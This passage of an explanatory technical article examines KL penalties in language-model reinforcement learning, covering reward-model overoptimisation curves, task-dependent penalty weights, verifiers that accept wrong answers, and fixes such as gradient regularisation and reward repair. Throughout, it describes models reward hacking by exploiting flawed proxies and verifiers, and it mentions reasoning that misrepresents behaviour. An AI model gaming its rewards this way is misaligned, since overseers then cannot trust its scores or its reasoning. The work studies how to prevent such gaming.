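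Suppose the original reference model gives a harmful response once in a million times, and the response becomes ten times as likely between each reset and the next. After six periods, the trained model always gives that response. Its divergence from the current reference never exceeds 2.3 nats, but its divergence from the original reaches 13.8 nats. A designer who resets the reference can keep a copy of the original and measure the divergence from it as well.

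## What a heavier penalty costs and what it buys

A designer who measures divergence from the original reference still has to decide how much to allow. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as that divergence grows. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and its scores counted as the true reward. The researchers used its labels on pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, without a KL penalty. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell.

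### The overoptimisation curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in true reward closely followed

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling

d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to each set of runs. (They have nothing to do with the KL weight β.) The constant a determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and b how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down.

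For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is a − b × ln d − b, so the true reward peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. The gain falls back to zero where ln d = a/b. The distance d at that point is e times the distance at the peak, so the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large. If the true reward peaks at 20 nats, for example, the model is no better than its starting point at about 148 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the same calculation gives a factor of 4.

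Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, or about 6 nats. It still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model made little difference to overoptimisation, though the researchers tried only two sizes. The larger model, with 6 billion parameters, started out better and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

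Gao and colleagues think the fall in true reward comes mainly from answers unlike the ones the reward model learned from, such as unusually long ones. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because the true reward would then keep rising, as in the earlier example with independent errors.

The experiment left out errors in human judgement, so real RLHF could do worse than these curves suggest. The curves also can't be used to compare methods at the same KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

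### A penalty compared with stopping early

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL weight. The weight did not change the true reward at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty affected the true reward only by making the model settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards.

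The penalty is still useful, because a model that settles before the peak will not go on to decline. This fits the finding by Coste and colleagues that a small penalty prevented overoptimisation when they trained on an ensemble. The penalty also lets a developer leave a run going without deciding when to stop it, though the developer still has to choose a β that makes the model settle near the peak.

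The result may not generalise. Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that it was sensitive to training settings, and they used only one size of language model and one size of reward model. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the model, which slows the drift from the starting point even at β = 0. They did not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

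*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's answers beat human-written ones. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the win rate at a given divergence but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

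Training with a tuned penalty has also outperformed training without one, as in the five-environment comparison by Laidlaw and colleagues. However, a penalty can look very good compared with a run that continued far past its peak performance, even if stopping that run earlier would have worked as well.

### The best weight depends on the task

Three studies show how much the effect of β can vary. In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that moves through a simulated home until its view matches a target image. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) taught small networks to reverse a sequence of seven binary tokens, rewarding them only if the whole output was right.

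| Success rate | Before training | Heavier penalty | Lighter or no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH test) | 63.1% | 76.3% (β = 0.001) | 77.2% (β = 0) |
| Navigation | 24.8% | 15.0% (β = 0.05) | 9.4% (β = 0.01) |
| Reversing sequences | about 1% | 85.5% (β = 0.04) | 33.4% (β = 0) |

In the mathematics study, the penalty had little to protect against. The reward and the test both checked the final answer, so a higher reward in training usually meant real progress. The penalty reduced accuracy slightly on all five tests, by 0.9 to 1.6 points at β = 0.001 and by less at β = 0.0005. A β this small hardly changes the optimal policy when rewards are this clear, which suggests that the penalty mostly slowed learning.

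The training method, AGPO, also had some of the penalty's usual effect. It modifies GRPO, a common method that encourages right answers as strongly as it discourages wrong ones when half of a group is right, with weights of 1 and −1. AGPO's weights are 0.45 and −1.45, so it mainly makes wrong answers less likely, and the model is less likely to settle on one way of getting a problem right. The table compares methods on the MATH test by how often one attempt was correct and how often at least one of 256 was.

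| Method | β | One attempt | Any of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 63.1% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 0.005 | 76.2% | 94.7% |
| REINFORCE | none | 74.1% | 92.3% |
| REINFORCE, right answers count one-tenth | none | 76.3% | 96.6% |
| AGPO | 0 | 77.2% | 96.6% |
| AGPO | 0.001 | 76.3% | 96.3% |

GRPO lost some of the starting model's range despite having the heaviest penalty. REINFORCE, a simpler method, lost even more, but recovered nearly all of it when right answers were given less weight. How the method weighted right and wrong answers mattered more for preserving range than β did. Xu and colleagues add that AGPO without a penalty got noticeably worse when training ran for hundreds of steps, so using β = 0 also requires knowing when to stop training.

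The navigation agent had the opposite problem, because its reward was a poor proxy. After learning from expert routes, it was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's next action, 0.1 for any other correctly formatted action and 0 for a badly formatted one. After training at β = 0.01, it matched the expert on 72.1% of single steps but completed only 9.4% of episodes. If each step were independently right 72.1% of the time, the agent would get ten in a row right only about 4% of the time. It had also trained only on situations along the expert's route, so it had not learned to recover from a mistake.

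Here the penalty limited the damage. At β = 0.05 the agent lost 9.8 points instead of 15.4, and 10.9% of its decisions to stop were wrong instead of 23.5%. An even heavier penalty would presumably have reduced the loss further, but at most it could have kept the agent at its original 24.8%, because no choice of β makes up for a reward that favors the wrong behavior.

Rewarding whole episodes worked better. With that reward and the same β of 0.01, a stronger version of the agent went from 50.8% to 51.4%, and a model that had seen no expert routes went from 0% to 26.2%. Training on whole episodes also used a learning rate one-tenth as large, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the heavy losses came from the choice of reward rather than from too light a penalty.

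In the sequence task, the reward was correct but rare. A random output is right once in 128 tries, so about 94% of groups of eight attempts contain no success at first, and the few that do provide all the information about reward. Kaddour also used each batch for several updates, which can move the model too far based on a handful of successes, and the penalty counteracts this.

A related test supports this explanation. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's reward term is zero, and only the penalty affects the update. Removing those groups raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7% in a version with eight tokens and groups of 32, because their penalty had kept the model from drifting while it learned from the other groups.

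This penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch, since networks trained from scratch have no trusted reference. It limited how fast the policy changed, but not how far it could eventually move. The collapse at β = 0 is therefore evidence for controlling the size of updates, which clipping or token masking can also do, but only weak evidence for penalizing distance from a fixed reference.

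Kaddour's own method builds the same kind of restraint into each update. It multiplies the old probability of each attempt by e^(score/β), where the scores have a standard deviation of 1 within the group, and trains the policy to match the result. On a ten-token task, the number of training steps needed to reach 1% error depended on β as follows:

| β | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
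| Steps | 72 | 67 | 96 | 141 | 260 |

The final error was 1% or less at every weight, so the main drawback of a heavier penalty was the extra time it took. A penalty on distance from a fixed reference can do more lasting harm, because it changes which policy is optimal.

### When the penalty preserves mistakes

A penalty can reduce accuracy by preserving errors that training would otherwise remove. Li, Pandey and Chen showed this in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), using a very small language model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. The model started with an accuracy of 0.44, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong.

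In one version, the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. Training without a penalty raised accuracy to 0.978 and cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong to about 2.5%. With the penalty at β = 0.3, accuracy reached only 0.821 and that share stayed at 13%.

The penalty pulls the model towards the optimal policy described earlier, which keeps the initial ratio of accepted wrong answers to correct ones. Even with β close to zero, that policy would have an accuracy of only about 0.87. At β = 0.3, it still gives some answers that the verifier rejects, which accounts for the rest of the loss in accuracy.

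Without the penalty, training on one problem affects the model's answers to the others. Suppose the verifier accepts 47 as an answer to 6 × 7 but rejects it for the other 63 problems. Whenever the model answers 47 to one of the others, training makes 47 less likely. The same parameters produce every answer, so 47 also becomes less likely for 6 × 7. This affects correct answers much less, because the model computes them from the numbers in the problem.

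A rough calculation shows when this helps. An accepted answer gets an upward push of 1 minus the model's pass rate, and a rejected answer gets a downward push equal to the pass rate. Suppose the pass rate is 50%, the model answers 47 equally often on each of 64 problems, and all the problems affect each other equally. If the verifier accepts 47 on only one problem, the total push on 47 is 0.5 − 63 × 0.5 = −31. If it accepts 47 on all 64, the total is +32, and training spreads the error.

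The direction can also change during training. If the verifier accepts the answer 47 on 48 of the problems, the total is 24 − 8 = +16 at a pass rate of 50%, but 4.8 − 14.4 = −9.6 at 90%, so the wrong answer may become more common at first and then decline.

The experiments broadly agreed with this account. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the unpenalised model's average accuracy was 0.840. At three times the learning rate, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the model, so problems could not influence each other, accuracy was 0.959 even when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer for every problem.

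Preserving the reference policy's proportions therefore hurts when training would have reduced the hacks and helps when training would have increased them. A designer can't easily tell which case applies. Which case applied depended on the learning rate as well as the verifier. At ten times the usual learning rate, even wrong answers accepted for a single problem became more common, and accuracy fell to 0.275. The simple calculation also omits other interactions between problems that were about as large as the one it describes.

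Li, Pandey and Chen have not tested the idea on large language models, where a shared error is more likely to be a common strategy than an identical answer. The idea may help explain the results of Moya and colleagues' digit task, in which copying the hint worked on every prompt and training made copying almost universal.

### Costs that appear later

Caution in one stage of training may also make the next stage less safe. In a June 2026 experiment, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of preferences at three values of β. They then continued with reinforcement learning against an ensemble of three small reward models, using accuracy on school maths problems as the true reward. Reward hacking in the second stage increased with the value of β used in the first.

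The proposed explanation is a loss of diversity. Models trained with a higher β gave less varied answers, which covered only a narrow part of the reward models' training data. The reward models still disagreed more about these answers, and reinforcement learning exploited their errors sooner. This is a little surprising because a heavier penalty usually keeps a model closer to the starting model, whose answers are more varied.

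The evidence is weak, because three settings would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The researchers also fitted a curve to estimate the best β, but three points reveal very little about its shape. The result supports checking how varied a model's answers are before a second stage of training, but it doesn't yet justify preferring a particular weight.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that a KL penalty can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable account of its behaviour.

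### Changing the gradient or the reward

Some researchers have tried to prevent reward hacking without holding the model close to a reference. In 2026, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed doing this with gradient regularisation, for both RLHF and verifiable rewards. The method penalises the size of the gradient, which measures how quickly the expected reward changes as the model's parameters change. This steers training towards solutions where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward. They hope that a high reward is more trustworthy if it does not depend on very exact parameter values.

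This avoids the problem in the multiplication experiment because it doesn't require the model to keep the reference policy's mistakes. But a stable solution can still be a hack. Suppose a single parameter controls the odds that a model gives an accepted answer, which earns a reward of 1. If the probability of an accepted answer is p, the gradient is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The gradient is just as small for a model that always hacks successfully as for one that is always correct. The method also has its own weight, which someone has to choose.

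Repairing the reward deals with the error directly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses people's preferences to learn a correction to a hand-written proxy. When a repair works, the designer can use a lighter penalty. In the three-response example, correcting the exploit's proxy reward from 5 to −5 would let the designer lower β almost to zero, and the expected true reward would approach 1.

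In RLHF, developers can make repairs by collecting new preferences during training and updating the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. They assumed that each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d, and that a and b stay the same. The gain in true reward is then

d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

With k rounds, the extra term moves the peak k times as far away and makes it k times as high. Four rounds would allow four times the gain, at 16 times the KL divergence. The researchers did not test this extrapolation and expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Still, it shows why new feedback could be worth more than a better β, which in their experiments changed only where the model stopped on the same curve.

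The value of a repair depends on which errors it removes. Li, Pandey and Chen made their verifier accept two wrong answers for each problem, one that was the same for every problem and one that was different for each. They compared removing the shared wrong answer with removing all the individual ones. Both repairs eliminated 64 faulty problem-answer pairs, so they would be equal by a simple count of errors.

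| Accuracy after training | Usual learning rate |
|---|---|
| Shared wrong answer removed | 0.987 |
| Individual wrong answers removed | 0.909 |

At three times that learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38, with a standard error of 9. Removing the shared answer gave the better result in nine of ten runs. The repaired verifier's average reward ended at 0.973 or higher in every condition, so a designer who watched only the reward would have missed the difference.
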